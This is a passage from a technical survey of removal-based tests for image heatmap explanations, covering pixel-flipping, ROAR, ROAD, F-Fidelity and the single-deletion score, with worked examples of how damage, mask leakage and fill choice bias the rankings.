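Removing isolated pixels should do little harm if the fill blends them into their surroundings. For this reason, Samek and colleagues used a simple inpainting routine in their 2020 review, and occlusion, LRP and Integrated Gradients all clearly beat the random order on two image networks. But even with inpainting, the Integrated Gradients curve fell early and then levelled off, and the dog photograph lost most of its score while looking almost intact.

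Samek and colleagues conclude that Integrated Gradients had in effect produced an adversarial example. They attribute such examples to the noisy gradients of image networks, which make the networks respond too strongly to certain small changes, and to the large number of pixels in an image, whose small effects can add up to a large one.

Suppose changing any one pixel slightly moves the class score by 0.002, up for some pixels and down for others. If a tester changes 5,000 pixels at random, the rises and falls mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.14. If the tester instead changes 5,000 pixels chosen by a heatmap, and every change lowers the score, the score falls by 10. A ranking computed from gradients is well suited to finding such pixels, because the gradient measures how the score responds to small changes. Unlike in Fong and Vedaldi's case, no search is necessary.

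The shape of the curve fits an adversarial effect. If the output had fallen early because the dog was removed, the remaining evidence should have disappeared soon afterwards, as it did for occlusion and LRP. But the support for this explanation is indirect, consisting of average curves and an enlarged photograph, and several of the reviewers helped to develop LRP.

It is also debatable whether Integrated Gradients failed here. The network was sensitive to the pixels the heatmap highlighted, but the heatmap was a poor guide to the pattern the network uses to recognise the breed.

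### How much of the fall can be damage?

In a 2022 paper, Brocki and Chung tried to estimate an upper limit on the damage. They blurred pixels instead of blanking them and measured the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They chose a blur strong enough that accuracy dropped to zero on completely blurred images.

1. Remove the least relevant pixels first and measure the area above the accuracy curve. This fall contains the damage and possibly some lost evidence, so the damage can't exceed it. They take the smallest such area among the methods, that of squared SmoothGrad, as the tightest limit.
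2. Allow for the pattern. Give each image a mask computed for a different, randomly chosen image, and shift it by 10 to 100 pixels in each direction. The borrowed mask keeps the method's typical pattern but carries no information about the image. If borrowed most-relevant-first masks cause a larger fall than borrowed least-relevant-first masks from squared SmoothGrad, add the difference to the limit.
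3. Subtract the total from the measured fall. The evidence lost lies somewhere between the result and the measured fall.

The table gives the areas, multiplied by 100, for the first 40% of pixels.

| Removal order | Measured fall | Most that can be damage | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 17.3 | 1.0 | 16.3 to 17.3 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 16.8 | 1.0 | 15.8 to 16.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.8 | 1.6 | 13.2 to 14.8 |
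| Gradient saliency | 12.6 | 1.7 | 10.9 to 12.6 |
| Random | 8.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 to 8.1 |

Only the ranges of the top two methods overlap, so the correction leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged. This is the best quantitative reply to the objection, and suggests that with a mild fill the damage need not spoil a comparison. The random order has by far the largest allowance for damage, which agrees with Wang and Wang's finding that scattered removal is destructive.

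However, the ceiling does not cover patterns that fool the network on one particular image, because a borrowed mask can reproduce only the damage a pattern does to any image. Brocki and Chung explicitly assume that the artefacts are not of this adversarial kind, so the allowance of 1.6 for Integrated Gradients leaves out the effect that Samek and colleagues described. The calculation also assumes that removing information never raises accuracy. The early rise in Brocki and Chung's 2023 experiment concerned logits and signed scores, but it shows that removing pixels can help the model, which could hide some of the damage.

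### What baselines and better fills can correct

Subtracting the random curve removes the damage only if random removal does as much damage as removal in the heatmap's order. In Wang and Wang's test, random removal probably did more damage than Grad-CAM's order. Brocki and Chung's masks, borrowed from other images, would be a closer baseline than random pixels or squares because they match the heatmap method's own pattern. A heatmap that beats these masks must contain something specific to its own image.

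Better fills also reduce the damage, as the studies of inpainting found. The two results on random order are consistent with this. Random removal did well in Wang and Wang's test with zeros and noise, and badly in the review by Samek and colleagues with inpainting, which repairs isolated pixels easily. The studies used different heatmap methods, so this is not a controlled comparison. A better fill may also not solve the problem completely because, as with the dog photograph, an image can look natural to a person and still be off-distribution for the network.

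Qiu and colleagues keep the fill and scale down the output instead. They train a separate detector that rates how normal each damaged image is, from 1 for the original image to 0 for a fully grey one, and multiply the class probability by this rating before computing the deletion score. They compared the heatmap method RISE with their own modified version of it, using a ResNet-50 on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with 20 object classes. Weighting the score reversed the ranking of the two methods. On the ordinary deletion score, where lower is better, RISE scored 0.187 and the modified version 0.212. On the weighted score, RISE scored 0.120 and the modified version 0.083.

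That reversal is weak evidence for the modified method, because the method uses the same normality rating to compute its heatmaps. The weighting can also worsen the problem it is meant to fix. It corrects overconfidence on strange images, but when damage has already lowered the score, it lowers the score further. Suppose two heatmaps both leave a probability of 0.5, but one leaves an image rated 0.9 for normality and the other an image rated 0.3. The weighted values are 0.45 and 0.15, so the second heatmap scores better because its removals damaged the image more.

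### Whether odd behaviour still counts

Some defenders of removal tests would accept that damaged images are unusual but deny that this matters, because the network's outputs on those images are still facts about the network. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) grant this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that for a single trained model, the cause of a drop in confidence is unambiguous, because the tester replaced some features and the prediction changed. On their view, asking what the model would have done if such inputs had been normal is asking about a different model, trained on different data.

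Hase and colleagues object that people expect a heatmap to reflect how the model learned to interpret features as evidence. On inputs unlike anything in training, the output depends heavily on things the training data did not determine, such as the random starting weights and the hyperparameters. Their example is a language model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. The tester removes a word by replacing it with a mask token that never occurred in that training. Every score then depends on the model's output for the mask token, which it could not have learned from the data.

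For example, two training runs might both give "excellent" a positive probability of 0.95, but when the mask token replaces the word, one gives 0.60 and the other 0.20. The measured importance of the word is then 0.35 in the first run and 0.75 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about it.

Hase and colleagues also compared ordinary text classifiers with classifiers whose training included incomplete texts. On a set of yes-or-no questions, a random search for the most damaging words to remove lowered confidence by 55.8 points in the ordinary models and by 31.6 points in those trained with incomplete texts. They take this as a sign that confidence is easier to push to an extreme when inputs are unfamiliar. As with Brocki and Chung's networks, part of the gap may come from differences in what the two kinds of model rely on.

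Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values, and researchers often picture this part as a thin curved surface, the data manifold. Training fixes a model's behaviour along this surface but hardly constrains it in directions that leave the surface. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves a consequence for heatmaps. Suppose the surface has $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$. Then for any model and any target heatmap, there is another model that gives identical outputs on all the data and whose heatmaps differ from the target by a mean squared error of at most $d/D$ (after rescaling the scores). The proof covers gradients, gradient times input and a simple form of LRP.

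Their example is a bank that scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender, coded 1 for men and −1 for women, and 0.1 on income. The bank adds the applicant's taxes, which are always 0.4 times income, and then adds to the score

$$1000 \times (0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes})$$

This term is zero for every real applicant, so adding it changes no decision. But the weights become 0.9 on gender, 400.1 on income and −1000 on taxes, and the heatmap makes it look as if only income and taxes matter.

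Anders and colleagues manipulated heatmaps, but their construction implies that a removal test could also give misleading results. A man with an income of 1 and taxes of 0.4 has a score of 1.0. Setting his income to zero without changing his taxes lowers the score to −399.1, while setting gender to zero lowers it to 0.1. The larger drop for income would make the misleading heatmap look correct. If the tester also adjusts the taxes to match an income of zero, the score falls only to 0.9. The test then correctly shows that gender matters nine times as much as income for real applicants.

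They also retrained image networks so that the heatmaps showed the number 42 for every image. The heatmaps had a structural similarity to the target of about 0.8, where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. When they kept only the part of each heatmap that lies along the data manifold, the original and retrained networks gave similar heatmaps again, so the retraining had mainly changed the part off the manifold.

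Ordinary developers don't manipulate their models this way. But ordinary training only loosely determines a model's outputs along the same directions, so the outputs a removal test records there may be partly accidental. They are useful to someone who expects damaged images in use, for instance from a scratched lens, but they are a poor guide to what the model relies on in intact images.

### How to spot the problem in a curve

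Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, point out that pixel-flipping and the insertion and deletion scores do not check whether the altered images are off-distribution. The tester has to look for signs of this separately.

A sudden drop after removing a tiny share of the pixels is suspicious, especially if the curve then levels off. The drop can still reflect lost evidence, since a network may rely on a small watermark. The tester should look at the altered images at that point. If the object is still plainly visible and no small cue has disappeared, the network is probably reacting to the change itself. The tester can also try a different fill, because lost evidence should lower the output under both.

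The least-relevant-first curve helps separate general damage from damage specific to one ranking. If it also drops immediately, the fill is probably disrupting the model wherever it is applied. If it stays high while the most-relevant-first curve collapses, the fill alone doesn't explain the collapse, but the altered pixels may still form an adversarial pattern.

If removing pixels in random order lowers the output faster than following a heatmap, the heatmap may be uninformative, or removing random pixels may simply do more damage to the image. Repeating the comparison with squares of equal size, or with masks taken from other images, can show which explanation is right. Damage from scattered removal may also be affecting the results if every method with scattered scores ranks above every method with smooth ones.

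The tester should record the class the model predicts after each removal, as well as the score of the original class. When Bach and colleagues flipped the pixels of a 3, the network's prediction changed to 8, which the altered digit resembled. If the model classifies photographs of dogs, teapots and lorries all as "checkerboard" after the same number of removals, the squares left by the removals probably caused the change.

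## Retraining and other repairs

A network may react badly to images with missing pixels because it never learned from any. Most repairs to the removal test therefore train the network on such images. They differ in which damaged images they use and in how far the resulting network departs from the one the heatmaps explain. ROAD instead leaves the network unchanged and tries to hide the gaps.

### Remove and retrain

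Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed remove and retrain (ROAR). The tester runs it separately for each heatmap method:

1. Train a network and compute a heatmap for every training image and every test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scored 10% of pixels with the data set's mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
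4. Repeat the training five times and average the accuracies.
5. Do the same with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced.

Lower accuracy after retraining indicates a better heatmap. Because the new network was trained on images with the grey gaps, the gaps themselves should no longer disrupt its predictions.

Hooker and colleagues justify retraining with an experiment on random removal. A ResNet-50 trained on intact ImageNet images reached 76.68% accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in the test images, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%. Networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held enough information to classify most images, and the first network had failed mainly because it had not learned to use them.

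The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of networks retrained after 90% of the pixels were removed. On intact images the accuracy was 84.5% for Food-101 and 66.7% for Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs. VarGrad, the last method listed, scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies across noisy copies of the image.

| Removal order | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.4 | 38.1 |
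| Sobel edge detector | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Gradient saliency | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.1 | 65.0 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad | 15.7 | 9.2 |

The three basic methods (gradient saliency, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients) and plain SmoothGrad all did worse than random order. When SmoothGrad chose nine tenths of the pixels for removal, a new network still classified food almost as well as on whole photographs. Hooker and colleagues write that the basic methods did worse than random order at every removal level, but guided backpropagation did better on Birdsnap with 10% removed (58.5% accuracy against 60.1%). Squaring the scores of the basic methods made them slightly better than random order. Only squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad beat random order by a wide margin. Hooker and colleagues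 noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image.

They also tried the opposite test, keeping the top-ranked pixels and retraining on those. All methods scored within a narrow range, so this version barely distinguishes between them.

ROAR requires training many networks. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 heatmap methods on three data sets, at five levels and with both versions of the test. This required 540 altered data sets, and they trained five networks on each, 2,700 in all. Few groups have the computing power for this. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three runs each, which already takes 120 training runs, and for that reason reported ROAR on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet.

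### The retrained network is a different network

Suppose every photograph of a horse in a data set carries the same watermark, and a network recognises horses by the watermark alone. A faithful heatmap highlights the watermark. ROAR removes the watermark from all the images and trains a new network, which learns to recognise horses by their shape. Accuracy stays high, so the faithful heatmap gets a bad score.

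Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they test is not the one the heatmap explains, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels weren't useful to the network or the same information exists elsewhere in the image. They expect redundancy to show up as a sharp drop at a higher removal level, once the last copy is gone. This doesn't help with the watermark heatmap, which gives the horse's pixels scores near zero. The removal level at which the horse disappears therefore depends on how those scores happen to be ordered.

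Hooker and colleagues found the same gap between model and data in a test on artificial data. They generated examples with 16 features, only four of which depended on the label, and fitted a linear model by least squares. Then they removed the twelve uninformative features first, as the worst possible ranking would. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held steady until all twelve were gone, 75% of the total, and they began removing the informative ones. They conclude that the test without retraining had wrongly given a useless ranking a good score.

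But all 16 features in their data also contain a large shared noise term, and a linear model can use the uninformative features to subtract that noise. A version with three features makes this easier to see. Let $z$ decide the label and let $\eta$ be noise:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta, \qquad x_3 = \eta$$

A model that computes $x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_2 + x_3)$ recovers $z$ exactly. Setting $x_2$ to zero changes its output to $z + \eta/2$, and it starts to make mistakes because it depends on $x_2$, even though $x_2$ alone carries no information about the label. A retrained model switches to $x_1 - x_3$ and loses no accuracy. The drop without retraining therefore correctly shows that the fitted model used $x_2$, and the flat curve with retraining correctly shows that the label can be predicted without it.

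### Reading the class from the gaps

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed this out, and *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* later developed it into a precise argument about mask leakage.

The argument uses mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which is the amount, in bits, by which knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the image after filling. The accuracy that a retrained network can reach depends on $I(x';C)$. With two equally common classes, for example, half a bit means that the best possible classifier is right between 75% and 89% of the time. This quantity splits into three parts:

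$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The tester wants to measure $I(C;x' \mid M)$, the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. The term $I(C;M)$ is the information in the mask alone. The last term is the information the mask adds once the filled image is known. When the fill hides the mask, this term is large and cancels the leak from the mask.

In a data set where the class is "left" if an object stands on the left of the picture and "right" otherwise, a good heatmap marks the object, and the tester paints it black. The remaining pixels don't depend on the class, so $I(C;x' \mid M)$ is zero. The mask alone reveals the class, so $I(C;M)$ is one bit. Since the black area is visible in the filled image, the mask adds no information to it and the last term is zero. The sum is one bit, so a retrained network can classify every picture correctly even though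 the object has been removed. ROAR would give this heatmap the worst possible score. If the fill blended in perfectly, the last term would be one bit, the sum would be zero, and accuracy would fall to 50%, as it should.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained only on the black-and-white masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for a network trained on the full images. When the removed pixels were filled with the mean colour, a small network could tell them from original pixels almost without error, so the masks were easy to recover. This leak of class information through the masks probably explains part of what Hooker and colleagues found, because a mask that follows the object contains information about the class and a random mask doesn't.

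Leakage also helps explain why the two removal orders disagree. It raises the retrained network's accuracy in both orders, but high accuracy counts against a heatmap under MoRF and for it under LeRF. With the mean-colour fill, smoothed Integrated Gradients was the worst of four related methods in MoRF order and the best in LeRF order.

### ROAD: a better fill and no retraining

The proposed remedy, remove and debias (ROAD), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. Pixels that share an edge with it get a weight of 1/6 and diagonal neighbours get 1/12, so the weights add up to one:

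$$x_p = \tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{q \in E(p)} x_q + \tfrac{1}{12}\sum_{q \in D(p)} x_q$$

Here $E(p)$ is the set of four edge neighbours of pixel $p$ and $D(p)$ the set of four diagonal ones. Neighbours may be missing too, so the equations must be solved together. If two missing pixels $u$ and $v$ lie side by side and their known neighbours contribute 0.4 to $u$ and 0.5 to $v$, then $u = 0.4 + v/6$ and $v = 0.5 + u/6$, which gives about 0.50 and 0.58. A large gap produces many such equations, but each involves only a few pixels, so a computer solves them quickly. ROAD then adds a little random noise, since otherwise a network could learn to detect pixels that are exact averages of their neighbours.

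The experiments compared rankings of eight heatmap methods by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, mean colour | CIFAR-10, linear fill | Food-101, mean colour | Food-101, linear fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| MoRF and LeRF, both without | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
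| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The last two rows support the main practical claim that retraining hardly changes the ranking with the linear fill, so a tester can skip it. Without retraining, evaluating one method on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR. Skipping it also means the recorded outputs come from the network that the heatmaps explain.

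The claim that the linear fill makes the two orders agree is much weaker. It holds on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. On Food-101 without retraining, which is how ROAD works in practice, the agreement fell from 0.32 to −0.03. The paper attributes this to curves lying so close together that small differences reorder the methods. It adds that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since one method may be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels. Both points are fair, but if the curves are that close on large photographs, the test has little power to separate methods there.

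The same paper tried fills from a generative network. They looked more natural and hid the mask better, but they sometimes added new patterns to the object and failed when most of the image was missing. The network also needed its own training run.

### Blurring a heatmap improves its score

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) applied the same check to ROAR and ROAD in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, which they revised for a 2026 workshop. They smoothed finished heatmaps with either a Gaussian blur or a filter that gives each pixel the highest score in its neighbourhood. Neither operation uses the network or the image, so by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, neither can add information about the network.

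They tried smoothing on nine kinds of map, including random scores and an edge detector, with three image data sets and three removal levels, which makes 81 comparisons for each test and filter. Smoothing improved the mean ROAR score in 74 comparisons with the neighbourhood filter and 76 with the blur, and the mean ROAD score in 76 and 78 respectively. It had no clear effect on the scores of Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are already coarse. These counts show only whether the score improved, and some of the differences were small.

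A heatmap's ROAR score can improve even as the heatmap stops depending on the network. In a two-pixel example, each pixel is 0 or 1 at random, and the label equals the first pixel. Only the first pixel carries information about the label, so removing the second loses nothing. A heatmap marks the first pixel for some networks and the second for others, so it carries information about the network. If the heatmap is then processed so that it always marks the first pixel, it gets the best possible ROAR score but no longer depends on the network.

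In the experiments with smoothed heatmaps, an improvement after blurring doesn't by itself prove that the removal test is at fault. A gradient heatmap may place more dots on the dog than on the grass, and blurring turns that difference in density into a usable ranking of pixels. Removal tests score this ranking, so a blurred map may be right to score better even though it holds no more information than the original.

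The results of two random baselines on CUB-200, another set of bird photographs, are harder to explain away. One baseline removed pixels scattered at random, and the other removed a single random rectangle of the same total area. Neither depends on the network or on the content of the picture. With half the image gone, retrained networks reached 71% after scattered removal and 28% after the rectangle. With 90% gone, the figures were 62% and 5%. A retrained network can infer scattered missing pixels from nearby ones, but it can't do that for a missing block.

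Retraining therefore seems to reverse the bias. Wang and Wang found that scattered removal did the most damage without retraining, which favoured heatmaps made of dots. After retraining, solid removal does the most damage, which favours smooth heatmaps and methods that remove whole objects. Song and colleagues found that a simple measure of mask roughness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy across methods. That could be partly because better methods also produce smoother heatmaps, so the random rectangles are better evidence. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already suggested the same effect, and reported that smoothing its own heatmaps brought their ROAR results level with those of the two methods that had scored best.

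Song and colleagues recommend reporting the roughness of the masks next to the score. A baseline that removes random blocks as large as the areas a heatmap marks would show more directly how much of the score comes from the masks' shape.

### Training once on random gaps

A network can also learn to handle missing content from training inputs whose gaps are chosen without a heatmap. Brocki and Chung, for example, trained networks on images with zeroed pixels. Hase and colleagues developed a version for text, which they call counterfactual training. For each text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens (words or pieces of words). They use random gaps because computing heatmaps during training could take hundreds or thousands of runs of the model per text.

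The result is a single network on which the tester can evaluate any number of heatmap methods, one text at a time. ROAR, by contrast, can only evaluate a method over a whole data set. Accuracy on intact texts fell by only 0.7 points on average over six data sets. The larger drawback is that the developer has to adopt the procedure before training, so it doesn't help someone who wants to check heatmaps of a network already in use.

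*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) trains a copy of a finished network a little further on inputs with random parts removed, up to a share $\beta$ of each input.

1. Take the $s$ highest-scored pixels of a heatmap.
2. Remove a random part of them, a share $\alpha$, instead of all of them.
3. Lower $\alpha$ if necessary, so that the number of removed pixels never exceeds the limit used in training.
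4. Record how much the accuracy of the fine-tuned copy falls, averaged over random choices.
5. Repeat with the lowest-scored pixels, where a small fall is good.

For an input with $n$ pixels, the limit in step 3 is

$$\alpha = \min\left(\alpha_{\text{orig}}, \frac{\beta n}{s}\right)$$

where $\alpha_{\text{orig}}$ is the share the tester would otherwise remove. With 1,000 pixels, $\beta = 0.1$ and $s = 600$, a tester who planned to remove half of the marked pixels would take out 100 and not 300.

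To check whether a test ranks heatmaps correctly, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to squared SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM heatmaps and assumed that less noise meant a better heatmap. They compared their test with plain removal, ROAR, and random partial removal on the original network, without fine-tuning. The table shows how well each test recovered the assumed order when removing the top-ranked pixels. In their correlation, −1 means perfect recovery and 1 means a complete reversal.

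| Test | CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | −0.68 | 0.81 | −0.69 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 | −0.83 | 0.63 |
| Random partial removal | −1.00 | 0.20 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM heatmaps on CIFAR-100 almost exactly backwards, with the noisiest on top. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to information leakage and possibly to poor convergence of the retrained networks. Leakage fits the result, because noise breaks up the shape of the mask, so the retrained network gets less information from it. The result also means that ROAR doesn't always favour solid masks. A solid mask removes more content but can also leak more information through its shape, and the balance may differ between data sets.

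Most of the improvement over plain removal came from removing a random part of the marked pixels, which requires no training. Fine-tuning changed the outcome in only one of the four columns. When the tests removed the lowest-scored pixels instead, all four tests recovered the order perfectly on both image data sets. On two text data sets with an older type of recurrent network, plain removal did about as well as F-Fidelity.

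Adding noise to a heatmap is also a limited stand-in for unfaithfulness. The experiment shows that a test can detect one heatmap getting gradually worse, but testers usually need to choose between two intact heatmaps from different methods. A test that only rewarded smoothness would pass on Grad-CAM, because noise makes a smooth heatmap rough. The fine-tuning also addresses only part of the problem. The limit in step 3 controls how many pixels are removed, but the pixels removed in training can lie anywhere in the image, while those removed in testing are concentrated in the region the heatmap marks.

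Zheng and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions, that the fall in accuracy under F-Fidelity grows with $s$ until $s$ reaches the number of pixels in the most influential group, and eventually shrinks. A tester could therefore find the size of that group from the value of $s$ at which the fall stops growing. The proof assumes that the heatmap ranks the pixels correctly, so the result can't be used to check the ranking.

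### One patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, close the gap between training and test images completely by giving up cumulative removal. Their in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) goes like this:

1. Fine-tune the network on ImageNet, replacing one randomly chosen patch with zeros in half of the images.
2. Divide each test image into 16 equal patches.
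3. Delete one patch, record how far the logit of the target class drops, and put the patch back. Do this for every patch.
4. Add up the heatmap's scores within each patch.
5. Compute Spearman's correlation between the 16 drops and the 16 sums, and average over all test images.

$$\text{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big( \big\langle A(x_n)_p \big\rangle_p ,\; \big\langle f(x_n) - f(x_n^{p}) \big\rangle_p \Big)$$

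Here $A(x_n)_p$ is the heatmap's sum in patch $p$, $x_n^{p}$ is the image without that patch, $r$ is the correlation and $N$ is the number of images. With four patches, the drops might be 3.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.2 and the sums 10, 2, 4 and 1. The two rankings differ only in the order of the second and third patches, so the rank correlation is 0.8.

Every test image with a missing patch now resembles half of the training images, and the gaps can't leak the class. The leak is $I(C;M) = H(M) - H(M \mid C)$, where the entropy $H(M)$ is the uncertainty about which part of the image is missing, and $H(M \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the class is known. If one of 16 patches is removed at random, $H(M)$ is four bits. Knowing that the picture shows a dog doesn't help predict which patch is missing, so $H(M \mid C)$ is also four bits and the leak is zero. In the example with the object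 on the left or right, $H(M)$ is one bit, and knowing the class reduces it to zero, so one bit leaks. Deleting segments that follow the outlines of objects would also leak some information about the class. Random removal protects the test because it doesn't depend on the image, whereas a removal order taken from a heatmap does.

Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 took about seven hours, and the same network can then be used to test all heatmap methods. Its accuracy rose slightly on intact images, from 76.1% to 76.9%, and from 41.9% to 54.0% on images without their most important patch.

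Hesse and colleagues also checked that the fine-tuned network still resembles the original. Its probabilities for the target class differed from the original's by 0.049 on average, while those of a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 differed by 0.133. The Grad-CAM heatmaps of the fine-tuned and original networks were also much closer than those of the two architectures. This is reassuring, but a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start would have been a stricter comparison than a different architecture.

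The score's rankings of heatmap methods changed little with the fill or the number of patches. Rankings from the zero fill correlated at 0.99 with those from random values and at 0.96 with those from a blur, with the network fine-tuned on the matching fill each time. Rankings from neighbouring choices of 4, 16 and 64 patches correlated at 0.90 or more.

Of the 23 methods, the best one that works on any network was a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over random starting images. It scored only 0.25 on the ResNet-50. BagNet-33, which adds up evidence from small local patches, scored 0.797 with its built-in heatmaps. Part of that lead must come from the network's design, since deleting one patch at a time gives nearly complete information about a network that works this way.

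Aligning the training and test images changed the results, but not dramatically. The ranking of methods after fine-tuning correlated at 0.89 with the ranking from the same test on the original network. Class activation methods such as Grad-CAM led on the original network, and Integrated Gradients led after fine-tuning. Taking absolute values hurt the better methods, whereas squaring had helped in ROAR. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the difference is due to the amount of deleted content. When they recomputed the heatmap after each step of an ordinary cumulative test, signed scores also did better there. The sign of a pixel's score may therefore be valid only for images close to the one that the heatmap explains.

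The score shares a weakness with the occlusion method. If a network can recognise a bicycle from either wheel, the score counts both wheels as unimportant, so a heatmap that marks them scores poorly. Hesse and colleagues concede that they ignore combinations of patches, but argue that any explanation simpler than the network itself is an approximation and that no single degree of simplicity is correct. This argument supports using the score as one of several measures, as they recommend.

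### About the model or about the data

According to *GANMEX* (2020), AOPC measures one particular trained model, while ROAR, which uses a series of retrained models, indicates how well a heatmap method finds the key features of the data set. The other repairs are closer to AOPC or to ROAR depending on which network produces the recorded outputs.

| Test | Network that produces the outputs | Trainings needed | What a good score is about |
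|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | A new one for each method and removal level | Hundreds or thousands | The data |
| ROAD | The original | None | The model, if it copes with the blurry fill |
| Counterfactual training | The explained network, trained on gaps from the start | One | That model |
| F-Fidelity | A fine-tuned copy of the explained network | One short run | A near relative of the model |
| IDSDS | The fine-tuned network, whose heatmaps it also tests | One short run | The fine-tuned model, one patch at a time |

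A ROAR score needs care even when it is read as a result about the data. A researcher who wants to know where in a medical scan the diagnostic information lies doesn't mind that retraining changes the network, but leakage and the shape of the mask still distort the answer. A fill that hides the mask would help with the leakage, though the network would still have to be retrained.

ROAR can be wrong about the cases that matter most for checking a network already in use, such as the watermark, because retraining teaches the new network to do without the shortcut. Fine-tuning on random gaps is less likely to cause this error, since the watermark remains in most of the training images and the network has little reason to stop relying on it.

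## Which heatmaps the test favours

A removal test can favour some heatmap methods even when it damages every image equally. A method may build its heatmaps with the same fill that the test uses to replace removed pixels, or start from the class whose output the tester records. Some recent methods train on the test score. Such methods can score higher without describing the network any better, though the advantage is not always unfair.

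### Heatmaps made by removing pixels

If a tester removes the same regions with the same fill that occlusion used to build its heatmap, no other heatmap can beat the occlusion heatmap at the first step, because occlusion has found the region whose removal lowers the output most. In the single-deletion test of Hesse and colleagues, an occlusion heatmap made with the test's patches and fill would score a perfect 1, because its values would equal the test's measurements.

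Those numbers also depend on how the network responds to the fill. Suppose an image has two regions, A and B, and the network's output is 0.9. Covering A with a black square lowers the output to 0.5. Covering B lowers it to 0.3, mainly because the network mistakes the square for another object. Covering both lowers it to 0.1. An occlusion heatmap made with black squares ranks B first. In a test that also uses black squares, it gets an AOPC of 0.47, while a heatmap that ranks A first gets 0.40. Now suppose the test uses inpainting instead, and the output is 0.4 after inpainting A, 0.8 after inpainting B, and 0.1 after inpainting both. The heatmap that ranks A first then gets the higher score, 0.43 compared with 0.30.

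Methods that use Shapley values, such as SHAP, overlap with the test even more. A region's Shapley value is the average rise in output when it is added to those already visible, over all possible orders. In the bicycle example, the network's output is 0.9 if either wheel is visible and 0.1 if neither is. Each wheel raises the output by 0.8 in the half of the orders where it comes before the other wheel, so it gets 0.4, and the background gets 0. Occlusion gives both wheels 0, because hiding one leaves the other visible. But the Shapley calculation needs a fill for the regions that are not yet visible. If the tester uses the same fill, the exact calculation has already used every image in the test.

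The baseline in Integrated Gradients acts like a fill, although the method doesn't remove regions. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero, so the blackest fur in a photograph of a black cat gets no relevance. A test with a black fill can't reveal this, because painting a black pixel black changes nothing. A grey fill reveals it by wiping out the cat, even though the heatmap ranks those pixels among the least important.

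When checking Integrated Gradients alone, there is good reason to match the fill to the baseline. With a black baseline, the method explains how the output on this image differs from the output on a black one, and a test with another fill measures a different change. This reason doesn't help in ranking several methods, because the choice of fill then decides which method has the matching baseline.

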